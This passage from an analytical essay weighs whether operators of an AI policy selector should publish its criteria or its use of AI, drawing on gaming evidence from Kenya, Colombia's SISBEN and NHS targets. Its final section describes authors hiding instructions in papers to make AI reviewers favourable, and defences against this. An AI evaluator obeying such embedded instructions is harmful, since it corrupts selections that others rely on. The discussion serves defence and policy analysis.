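| Strategy-robust rules | $3.71 (0.07) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Switching to robust rules and disclosing them raised the error by only 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Both increases are relative to the secret standard rules, because a decision-maker who kept its rules secret would use those. The disclosed robust rules did 11% worse than secret robust rules.

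The robust method therefore reduced the cost of transparency by 59%, from 86 cents to 35 cents. The standard error of that reduction is 18.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the cost to nearly all of it.

The experiment did not find the loss of accuracy expected from a robust rule when nobody games it. The secret robust rules were slightly more accurate than the secret standard ones, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). A decision-maker in this setting would have risked little by choosing the robust rule, even if it expected to keep the formula secret.

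Across all the rules, only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour in the secret group, which had to guess the formula, were in the direction that the rule rewarded, against 75% in the informed group. In the secret group for income, participants seem to have sent more texts, which lowered their pay, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

These mistakes did less harm than those in the loan models, where good borrowers who misjudged a pass mark lost the whole loan. In Kenya, payments rose or fell by a fraction of a cent with each text, so a wrong guess cost very little. An AI that adopts only one proposal is closer to the loan models, because an author who guesses slightly wrong can have the whole proposal rejected.

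### How far to trust the percentages

The advantage of robust rules is fairly well established for all the traits together, but not for income alone. When participants knew the formula, the robust rules' error across all traits was 11% smaller than that of the standard rules (p = 0.021). For income, the error was 5% smaller, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.495).

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's (2026) online appendix gives two reasons to be cautious about the 23% figure. The researchers preferred traits for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably, so they probably picked rules more prone to gaming than usual. They also repeated the analysis using only people they had never paid for the behaviours in the rule. In that group, the standard rules had a smaller error when disclosed ($4.68) than when secret ($5.12). The $5.12 figure has a standard error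 of 45 cents, so this does not show that disclosure helped, but it leaves open the possibility that practice in the earlier weeks made people better at gaming. The robust rules still did better than the standard ones after disclosure in this group, with an error of $4.11.

The rules were also poor predictors. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate for those traits. Most of the $3.78 error had nothing to do with gaming, which makes the percentage increases look small. If the same gaming had affected a rule with an error of $1, and the squared errors added up, disclosure would have raised the error to about $2.87 under the standard method and $1.94 under the robust one. A selector with a good measure of learning could therefore lose a much larger share of its accuracy than the Kenyan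 rules did.

### What would differ for policy proposals

The experiment's conditions favoured secrecy because participants had little chance to work out a hidden formula. They faced each one only briefly, and nobody saw a disclosed version first. A lobby that submits policies every year would learn much more about a selector's hidden criteria, so it would gain less from their publication. In this respect, the 23% is probably an overestimate of what a selector's operators would lose by publishing their criteria.

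Two other differences suggest that they would lose more. The first is that the stakes are larger. In the linear model, people who value a higher score a hundred times as much change their behaviour a hundred times as much. The researchers found that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, but they tested this only with payments of a few dollars. The stakes for a textbook company competing for a national contract are far outside that range.

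The second is that a selector picks one winner, while the error in the experiment is an average over everyone who received a payment. A rule with a small average error could still choose badly if its largest errors were at the top of the ranking, and the experiment did not test this.

### Whether a selector's operators could measure gaming costs

If the selector's operators could estimate how easily authors can change each feature of a proposal, they could predict how much accuracy the selector would lose if they published its criteria. Björkegren and colleagues predicted that disclosing the robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the actual 9.3%. Their model was much less accurate for standard rules, predicting an error of $7.78 after disclosure when the actual error was $4.64. They suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, which may not require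 precise estimates.

Operators could try to copy the experiment with a practice competition, inviting several hundred people to write school policies for a cash prize, giving each writer a randomly chosen set of weights, and seeing how the proposals change. Each writer would need to take part only once. When Björkegren and colleagues re-estimated the costs using a single week from each participant, and averaged the results over many random choices of week, they got almost the same answers. But the study had data from well over a thousand people, and the writers would have less skill and less at stake than a real lobby.

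Gaming would also be harder to identify in school proposals. Sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, so the researchers could treat every change in behaviour as gaming. A change to a school proposal might be a real improvement, so somebody would have to judge the merit of every practice entry.

The operators would also need to know how well past policies worked. The Kenyan researchers could ask people about their incomes, but no survey can measure how much children will learn from a policy that has only been proposed. Trials of school programmes could supply some of this information. Because these programmes were not written for an AI selector, they would also show what proposals look like before anyone tries to game the criteria. But trials cover only some kinds of policy, and they provide little evidence about proposals unlike those already tested.

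Asking experts how easy each feature is to fake would be cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various phone habits. The correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was only 0.30. The respondents' predictions implied that outgoing calls are about 1.4 times as hard to fake as outgoing texts, but the experiment found they are about 14 times as hard. In a simulation, a rule for predicting income based on these guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the experimental measurements, but a rule for predicting intelligence achieved no improvement. A panel of former officials and lobbyists, who would know how people write proposals, might do better.

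The operators might prefer to revise the criteria after each selection instead. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach using the costs they had measured. The standard method came close to the robust rule after about four revisions, but then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than it would have with no revisions. A phone app can easily go through four revisions, but a policy selector would have to choose four rounds of public policy using criteria that proposers were already exploiting.

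AI models could make the practice competition much cheaper by writing thousands of proposals under different weights. Operators could then see which features a capable writer can inflate with a few changes to the text. But they would not learn which of those changes a real proposer would be willing to submit.

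## Whether to tell proposers that an AI makes the choice

Everyone in the Kenyan experiment knew that an app would judge them, even those who never saw its formula. A selector's operators could also withhold the fact that an AI makes the choice, and let proposers assume that a committee of officials reads their policies. Whether this would help depends on how people behave when they think a machine is judging them. Most of the evidence on that comes from hiring.

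### How people present themselves to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, which the paper calls the AI assessment effect.

They first looked for it on Upwork, a website for freelancers, by advertising the same event-planning job twice. One advert said that an AI would assess applications, and the other said that a person would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Those who expected an AI averaged 4.41, and those who expected a person averaged 4.02. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), which researchers usually call small. Upwork did not allow proper random assignment, so other differences between the two groups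 may have contributed.

Study 1 randomly assigned 513 participants to imagine applying to a college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. It told them nothing about the task. Those assigned to the AI said they would be more analytical (an average of 6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.44) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82, d = −0.43). The two groups differed far more in how strongly they believed that the assessor puts analytical qualities first (5.79 for the AI against 4.19 for the person, d = 1.23).

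In Study 3, 1,138 people answered similar questions twice, at least four days apart. Those who heard nothing about an assessment the first time rated their analytical approach at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI (d = 0.26 between the last two). People therefore adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. If an employer required a score of 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. That threshold is illustrative, and some of the 27% is probably ordinary drift, since few people answer a questionnaire identically twice. People facing the AI also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and attention to ethical and social considerations.

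Three later studies used a ranking task. In the first two, the task could earn participants a place in a paid research pool, and the last study closely followed that design. Participants ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four, so a lower total means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. The table shows the median totals.

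| What participants heard | Study 5a | Study 5b | Study 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person assesses you | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An AI assesses you | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| An AI does, but consider why your expectations of it may be wrong | 20 | – | – |
| An AI does, and it may be able to weigh emotion and intuition | – | 21 | – |
| An AI assesses you first, and a person makes the final decision | – | – | 19 |

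Questioning people's beliefs about the AI removed the effect in Study 5a, and contradicting those beliefs reversed it in Study 5b. Adding a human decision in Study 6 weakened the effect but did not remove it. The differences between AI and human assessment were small in all three studies (r between 0.06 and 0.15).

Nobody had told these participants what the AI valued, so they adapted to their own guesses. Announcing that an AI selects policies, without saying how, could therefore distort proposals too. Someone proposing a school policy might guess that the AI favors proposals with figures, and replace a plan to reduce bullying with something easier to count. Residents would then lose the plan even if the AI would have given it full credit.

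The experiments probably overstate how often that would happen. Participants could call themselves analytical without giving anything up, but a proposer who drops part of a policy loses something they wanted. A lobby would also study the selector's past choices rather than rely on a hunch. A teacher submitting a first proposal is more like the participants, and knowing about AI may not help much. In a sample representative of the US population, Goergen and colleagues detected no difference in the effect between people who knew more about AI and people who knew less.

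Publishing general criteria as well may not solve the problem. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. All the workers knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that the top 30% for each picture would earn a bonus. About half expected ChatGPT to judge the captions, and the rest expected a graduate student to.

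People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than the other group (251 characters against 229) in less time, and pasted text into more of them (20.1% against 10.4%). Among captions of the same length, theirs scored lower by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI did the grading. ChatGPT also gave their captions lower marks overall (6.05 out of 9 against 6.32), so if they were trying to suit ChatGPT, they failed. The human graders, who liked long captions, gave theirs slightly higher marks overall.

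Almog and colleagues suggest that people try harder for a human judge because human praise pleases them more. That might apply to a parents' group writing a school policy, but seems less likely to apply to a textbook company, which wants the contract whoever awards it.

### Whether AI evaluators favor AI-written text

A proposer who knows that an AI will choose can have another AI write the proposal. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-written text has an advantage when a language model chooses. They showed language models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to choose. The table shows how often the models picked the GPT-4 version.

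| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

AI-written descriptions may be better, in which case people would choose them too, so the evidence of bias is the gap between the columns. But only 13 people took part, and the language models tested are now several generations old.

A proposer may not need to know which model makes the choice, because text that appeals to one AI seems to appeal to most of them. Laurito and colleagues had five models judge one another's text, and Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of those choices. After accounting for each model's general taste for AI text and the general appeal of its writing, models favoured their own text by about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 5, so there may be no such preference.

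Hiring studies give more mixed results. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 human résumés and then judge them. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. When the rival résumé came from another AI, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own work, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference.

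If everyone writes with AI, the advantage depends on which AI they use. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score the letters out of 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favored writing model gained 0.45 points over the average. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest gain was 0.12. In the worst pairing of writer and evaluator, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost out because of the model they had used.

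The evaluators were mostly rewarding style, such as how readable a letter was and how closely it matched the job advert. They consistently marked down letters from two small models that run free on a laptop. A teacher might use a model like these while a company pays for a better one. The gaps were smaller with a CV, which suggests that hard facts leave less room for style. A school policy can include such facts, like a costing or the results of a local trial, but its most important claims are forecasts.

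The closest evidence to policy proposals comes from *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), in which student teams wrote 70 one-page research proposals, about half of them with an AI collaborator. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals an average of 3.90 out of 5 and the others 3.76 (d = 0.51), while human reviewers gave both groups 3.61. GPT-4.1 and the reviewers disagreed most about how broadly the ideas would apply. GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others, while the reviewers rated them 0.16 points lower. An AI selector with the same weakness might adopt a school policy because it sounds as though it would work everywhere.

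The sample was small, and the disagreement between GPT-4.1 and the human panel over average scores could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Teams with and without AI tackled the same research question in only one case out of 20, so GPT-4.1 may have given some topics higher scores.

AI evaluators may also favour particular opinions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) finds that most of the models it tested preferred résumés expressing trust in AI to those expressing scepticism, even though the sceptical ones were constructive and stressed accountability and human oversight. The effect was limited compared with that of real differences in qualifications. In an AI that selects policies, though, such a bias could count against any proposal to have people check the AI's work. Proposers who knew that an AI was choosing could also exploit the bias by adding praise of AI to unrelated policies.

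### Whether naming the AI puts people off

Evidence from hiring suggests that knowing an AI would judge their policies would deter few people from submitting them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, invited 2,535 real applicants to record answers to interview questions, telling some that an AI would evaluate them and others that people would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower among those told that an AI would evaluate them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

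The recorded format reduced participation far more. Only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, while 68% took part in a live one with a person and 85% of a comparison group confirmed their interest when no interview was required. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) similarly reports that 75% of candidates invited to an AI interview did not complete it. How a selector collects proposals may therefore affect participation more than what its operators say about who reads them.

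Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) reports that job applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked the AI, possibly for convenience, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The AI identified itself, but applicants knew that human recruiters would review the interview, as Jabarian explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025). Their acceptance of the AI is therefore weak evidence about how people would feel if an AI made the final decision.

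Not every kind of AI assessment leads people to polish their image. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) cites research in which candidates in AI interviews spoke less and tried less to manage the impression they gave, largely because of stress, uncertainty and the lack of a human reaction. Someone writing a policy has weeks to revise it and isn't on camera, so the studies of written self-descriptions are probably the better guide to how proposers would behave.

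### The case for concealment

If proposers believe that officials will read their policies, they have no reason to tailor them to an AI. They won't add praise of AI, hide instructions to an AI reader in the text, or drop a plan to reduce bullying because they assume a computer can't appreciate it. And withholding a judge's identity isn't always wrong. Academic journals routinely conceal who reviewed a paper so that reviewers can be frank, and few authors feel deceived.

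However, the experiments compared people who expected an AI with people who expected a person, and did not test what happens when an organisation doesn't say which it uses. Goergen and colleagues did survey 1,421 job applicants whom Equalture, a recruitment software company, had assessed without telling them who or what was judging them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69. Those who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adapting their behaviour more, though the link was weak (r = 0.12).

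Saying nothing about who makes the choice would therefore bring only part of the benefit, and that part will presumably shrink as AI assessment becomes more common. To get the rest, the operators would have to lie to proposers and say that a person makes the choice. Even that would not keep AI-written text out of the proposals, because people already use language models to write grant applications for human reviewers.

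The operators can also reduce the advantage of tailoring without hiding anything. Xu and colleagues told the evaluating model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined its vote with those of smaller models. These changes reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63% across the models they tested. Żatuchin cites work in which rewriting two answers in the same style cut a model's preference for its own by a third to a half. The operators could have every proposal rewritten in one style before the AI ranks it, although the rewriting might introduce errors into the policies. The better such measures work, the less the operators gain from hiding that an AI makes the choice.

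### The case against concealment

The most serious objection to concealment is that it deceives people about who governs them. In Lazar's example of the litter constables, nobody can tell whether the person giving orders has any authority. If the AI's role were concealed, residents would make a worse mistake, because they would attribute the AI's choices to a committee that doesn't exist.

The comparison with journals fails for a related reason. An author doesn't know the reviewers' names but knows that they are people and that an editor chose them and answers for them. An AI that nobody may overrule has no equivalent of that editor. Its authority would have to come from residents or their representatives, who cannot authorise an AI they have never heard of. Proposers are residents too, so the operators can hide the AI from them only by hiding it from the people who would have to authorise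 it.

Thompson's second-order publicity does little to justify keeping the AI's role from proposers. Operators could openly defend a rule such as "we do not say who reads the proposals" for a small grant scheme, where a minister remains responsible for the result. The rule is much harder to defend when it hides who makes public policy.

By Sidgwick's own standard, a defender could appeal to better schools to justify the deception only if the secret could reasonably be expected to last, and it probably wouldn't. The officials supposed to sit on the committee would know that they never met. The secret would also show in the accounts, because human readers cost far more than an AI. Almog and colleagues paid $11.67 to have an AI grade every caption in their experiment, and $6,480 for three graduate students who spent an average of 54 hours each. People would soon ask how a government with no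 budget for readers had chosen among hundreds of long proposals in an afternoon. Once residents found out, they would have good reason to doubt whatever else the operators had told them about the selection.

A few people who can use the secret will probably learn it before the public does. Suppose a teacher's school policy is worth 6 points, a company's is worth 5.8, and the selector adds half a point to anything written in AI prose.

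| Who uses AI prose | Teacher's score | Company's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0 | 5.8 | Teacher |
| Both | 6.5 | 6.3 | Teacher |
| Only the company | 6.0 | 6.3 | Company |

The better policy wins if everyone knows about the AI or if no one does, but it loses if only the company knows. Trying to conceal the AI is likely to leave only the company knowing, because a company, unlike a teacher, can hire a former official. Xu and colleagues found an advantage of 23% to 60% in their simulations, which gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge could help against rivals who write by hand. It would help less against rivals who already use AI for other reasons.

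Openness doesn't make the contest equal, since the company may still have the better model. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a similar limit in Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi's model of hiring. Applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, and their choice reveals something about their ability. If firms use this information without applicants knowing, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. Even when everyone knows how firms use the choice, weak applicants are worse off than under random assignment.

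Finally, people cannot contest a machine's decision properly if they think a committee made it. Language models make some mistakes that people would not think to look for in a committee's work. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order in which a model saw two descriptions decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items. A losing proposer who knew an AI had made the choice could ask the operators to repeat the comparison with the order reversed. The operators could do this without being asked, but no outsider can check that they do while they conceal the AI's role.

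Knowing about the AI would also let residents demand a human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI reacted better to the organisation when a human manager then reviewed the decision. If the AI has the final say, no human reviews its choices. Residents might reasonably object to this, but concealing the AI's role would keep them from finding out.

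### Saying that an AI may decide

The operators could say only that an AI may make the choice. If an AI always makes it, that statement is technically true but misleading. The statement would probably change little anyway, since the applicants in the Equalture survey suspected an algorithm without being told about one.

The operators could make the statement honest by letting a human panel decide some of the time. They might announce that the panel will choose in one round out of four, and draw lots for those rounds after the proposals arrive. As with the random patrols in Lazear's model, proposers couldn't predict the draw from past results, so they would have to write for both the panel and the AI. Study 6 gives some reason to expect less tailoring, though its participants believed that a person would always make the final decision. The panel could also rank the options in the rounds the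 AI decides, which would show how often the panel and the AI disagree. The AI would no longer make every choice, though some residents may prefer that.

Operators could also announce that an AI decides but withhold which model it is. If AI systems all tend to favor AI prose, this won't stop proposers from writing in it. But it would stop them from running a copy of the selector's model on thousands of drafts and submitting the one that scores best, which is a much more powerful way to game the selection. Residents would lose less than if the operators hid the AI altogether, since they would still know what kind of decision maker to question. The law may decide part of this for the operators, since some jurisdictions already require employers to disclose AI assessment.

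The operators could also delay the announcement until after the first selection. That would prevent tailoring in the first round only, because later proposers would know that an AI makes the choice. The operators would also have to admit that they had misled everyone who took part.

Studies 5a and 5b suggest announcing the AI and correcting false beliefs about it at the same time. The operators might tell proposers that the selector gives credit for benefits that are hard to count, such as less bullying, if this is true. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) advises companies to be radically transparent about what their AI evaluates, and to check regularly whether applicants are becoming more alike. But a proposer who learns that the selector rewards reductions in bullying may find it easier to change how schools record bullying than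 to prevent it.

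## What happened in real selection systems

Colombia's experience with SISBEN, a poverty score that helps decide which families can receive state benefits, showed on a national scale that changing a record is often easier than changing the thing it describes.

### What Colombian officials did with a poverty formula

Municipal staff began interviewing families for SISBEN in 1994. The first version gave points for about 24 answers on schooling, housing, utilities, and the household's size and income. The points added up to a score between 0 (poorest) and 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and entered the answers itself.

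Sometime after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp break then appeared in the scores at exactly 47. The data, described in an earlier and longer version of the study (Camacho and Conover, 2010), cover about 18 million urban residents between 1994 and 2003. There was no clear break at 47 before 1998, but from then on many more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

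Officials could get some families into the insurance scheme by changing one answer. In the list of weights that Camacho and Conover reproduce, a cement floor is worth 3.7 points and a dirt floor nothing. Recording a cement floor as dirt would lower a family's score from 50 to 46.3, which was low enough to qualify.

To find out how the cheating worked, Camacho and Conover used the formula to recalculate the scores from the recorded answers. Most of them matched the recorded scores, so the officials who cheated had mostly changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. A few cheated more crudely, and eight municipalities recorded a score of zero for 14,354 families.

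Camacho and Conover then looked for families whose results on all four parts of the questionnaire matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They flagged the municipalities and months with the most matches, which covered about 415,000 people. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of those in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all scored 31 and had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions.

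Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the break at exactly 47. The formula itself does not favour scores just under 47. It allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the number that lead to each score doesn't jump at that point. A recession in 1999 may have made more families poor, but independent household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 show no break. The mix of neighbourhoods interviewed stayed roughly constant, so municipalities had not switched to interviewing poorer ones.

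It is less certain that the formula alone set off the cheating. Camacho and Conover believe that its release made cheating much easier, but they had no municipalities without the formula to use as a comparison. Families were also learning during these years that they needed a low score, not just an interview. Earlier, when many people thought an interview was enough, local politicians had courted votes by holding many interviews before elections. Officials also had the government's software, so even without the formula, a patient official could presumably have found which answers lowered a score by trying them out.

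The cheating followed political incentives. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party and run for other posts later. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been closer. When competitiveness was one standard deviation higher, the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. This link did not appear at other times of the year or in the year before an election. Camacho and Conover also found a smaller break where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers. Local monitoring may have discouraged fraud in these places, but the differences are tiny (0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations), and such places may be more honest for other reasons.

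Camacho and Conover roughly estimate in their working paper that officials changed the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been poor in ways that the formula missed, in which case the false answers corrected a bad rule, like the prisoner's lie in Cofone and Strandburg's parole example. Camacho and Conover raise this possibility without settling it, but say the cheating was probably wasteful if political connections decided who benefited.

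Only officials received the SISBEN formula, so the case does not test full disclosure. Those officials also controlled the data and could win votes by changing them. Without the formula, families could not check their own scores, let alone notice errors in a neighbour's. The closest equivalent for an AI selector would be to disclose its weights only to politicians and then let them supply the forecasts for their own proposals.

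Knowing the formula also helped expose the cheating, because Camacho and Conover needed it to recalculate the scores. But a selector's operators could not use most of their methods. A break in the scores is visible only when thousands of cases fall near a fixed cutoff. A selector ranks a handful of proposals against one another, so nobody has a reason to aim for a particular score, and a few inflated figures would be hard to tell from optimistic ones.

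### What Colombia gained and lost by hiding the formula

Colombia introduced a second version of SISBEN in 2003, with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Because it made these changes together, the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effects of the others. Secrecy did not end manipulation. Camacho and Conover cite a study that documents cheating by individuals under the second version.

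The planning department designed a fourth version in 2016, which adds a prediction of each person's income. According to *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma asked the department which variables it used to predict income, how it measured them, and which studies supported the choice. The department replied that the information was confidential because people who knew it might alter their answers, which it said would be fraud and might endanger the country's "macroeconomic and financial stability".

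People therefore know the questions and their own result, but not how the algorithm calculates that result. Lopez objects that they cannot understand or challenge a score that affects their access to 18 national programmes. Five years later, Fundación Karisma (2025) reported that the algorithm, which now sorts people into four groups from A to D, was still confidential.

The mass fraud after 1997 gives the department good reason to fear more. But officials carried out that fraud, and they may know a formula that is kept secret from the public. Families can also distort their answers without knowing the weights, because anyone can guess that owning a washing machine won't make a household look poorer. Hiding the weights does make it harder to work out how much to lie in order to qualify, which is probably its main benefit.

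The department also planned a defence that works whether or not the formula is secret, which was to compare people's answers with at least 34 other databases, including tax, pension and property records. An early comparison flagged 653,000 cases in which the person seemed to have a high income or was listed as dead in another database. Lopez worries about the surveillance this involves, and about a system that puts more effort into finding liars than into finding the poor. A policy selector could check facts such as a school's current costs or results in the same way, with less of a privacy objection, but it could not check forecasts this way.

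Secrecy makes these checks harder to contest. Someone the department wrongly flags needs to know which record caused the flag, so Lopez recommends letting people demand the reasons for a flag as well as for a score. According to Privacy International, the UN's expert on extreme poverty later urged Colombia not to let the classification exclude people automatically.

A data-driven approach can be fast. During the pandemic, Colombia paid 2.9 million people within two weeks, according to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, which held a discussion of the payments titled "Chosen by a secret algorithm". The payments were fast because the data was ready, and publishing the formula would not have slowed them.

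### Real gains and gaming in English hospitals

Officials who learned the formula for SISBEN, Colombia's poverty index, could use it only to cheat, since recording a cement floor as dirt doesn't improve anyone's housing. A hospital that learns how the government will judge it can cheat too, but it can also respond by treating patients sooner.

Under a system that the UK government introduced for England, each trust in the National Health Service (NHS) received a public rating of zero to three stars every year from 2001 to 2005. Trusts are the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other NHS services. The ratings depended mainly on a few key targets, which the trusts knew in advance. Trusts that did well gained more independence, and managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan, who had helped to develop the ratings, and Christopher Hood examined the results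 in two articles. The table combines figures from Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, and Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

| Target | Before | After | Signs of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| See emergency patients within 4 hours | 23% stayed longer (2002) | 5.3% stayed longer (April–June 2004) | Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was sure of seeing them in time |
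| Reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | 1 of 17 ambulance trusts exceeded the target (year to March 2000) | 14 of 17 did (year to March 2005) | A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times |
| Admit patients for planned treatment within 9 months | 185,000 had waited longer (March 1998) | 41 had (March 2005) | Nine trusts had made improper changes to their waiting lists |

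The ambulance records show the same pattern as the Colombian scores. Where nobody has altered the records, the number of calls answered in each successive minute falls gradually. In the trusts with suspicious records, the number jumped at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified slightly slower responses. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

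Some of the gaming harmed patients. An eye department in Bristol met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Family doctors had a target of offering an appointment within two working days, and many met it by refusing to book further ahead. In a survey, 30% of patients said they could not make an appointment three or more working days in advance.

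Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organisations gamed the targets, from 7% to 33% depending on the study. These figures are not a national estimate, because nobody checked the data systematically and much of the evidence was found by chance or through inquiries into something else.

Gaming makes the size of the improvement uncertain, and patients' own reports suggest that it was smaller than the official figures showed. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Some patients may have misremembered. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a history of NHS waiting, cites research that found little increase in the total amount of hospital treatment. Hospitals had shortened the longest waits partly by treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of others with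 more urgent needs.

Comparisons with the rest of the UK suggest that much of the gain was real. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Auditors who checked records at 55 English trusts concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trends. But the government had announced a large increase in funding in 2000, so the targets may not account for all of the gain.

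Bevan and Hood think that publishing the targets and results as events unfolded made gaming worse, because honest managers could see rivals being rewarded for good figures and learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage. But a publicly known target does not always lead to gaming. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* points out that every UK country had the eight-minute target, but only England combined it with ratings that put an organisation's reputation at risk. In Wales, ambulances continued to reach only about half of the most serious calls within eight minutes. The pressure to meet the target seems to have caused both the improvement and the gaming in England. An AI selector cannot reduce that pressure much, because the reward for being selected is having one's policy become law.

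If the government had kept the targets secret, hospitals would have had less reason to falsify emergency waiting times, but also less reason to shorten them. The Colombian case does not show this drawback of secrecy, which is greatest when the published measure is close to what people want, such as a short wait for an ambulance. The star ratings were a much poorer measure of the quality of treatment, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

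Bevan and Hood wanted to keep the targets, because nobody wanted the old waiting times back. They recommended making the assessment less predictable and setting up an independent body to check the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed. They also suspected that the government preferred not to look closely for gaming, since evidence of it would cast doubt on the successes it had reported. The operators of an AI selector would have a similar motive to accept good figures from a policy they had already announced as its choice.

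### Hidden messages to AI reviewers

Hospital managers and Colombian officials had to know what their systems measured before they could game them, but an author can sometimes influence an AI evaluator without knowing any of its criteria. In 2025, it emerged that some researchers had hidden instructions in their papers telling any AI reviewer to be favourable. A human reader would normally miss these instructions, but an AI processes them with the rest of the text.

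*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies showing that instructions inserted into a paper can change an AI's review, and that an AI may resist these instructions in one setting but not in another. It also describes subtler methods that use no instructions. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

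Keeping the weights secret does not prevent an author from adding a message that tells the AI to choose their proposal, because the author only has to suspect that an AI will read it. The wording of the operators' instructions to the AI may be more sensitive than the weights, since an attacker could write a message to fit it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) recognises this trade-off for academic journals, and argues that openness about an AI's instructions and procedures should let authors hold reviewers to account and contest their reviews without making manipulation needlessly easy.

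It also says that defences designed for peer review remain limited. Those it lists include deliberately attacking the system to find its weaknesses, restricting which text the AI will treat as an instruction, and keeping records that an auditor can inspect. A selector's operators could do all of this without hiding the criteria. They could also publish every proposal as a complete file before the AI chooses. Outsiders were able to find the messages to AI reviewers because the papers were public, and rival proposers would have a strong reason to search one another's files.

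Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, argues that such manipulation can occasionally do some good. In his model, human referees can read a paper themselves or hand it to an AI. If the AI is bad at assessing papers and takes almost no effort to use, referees may delegate everything to it. The reviews then contain too little information about quality, and the system can collapse.

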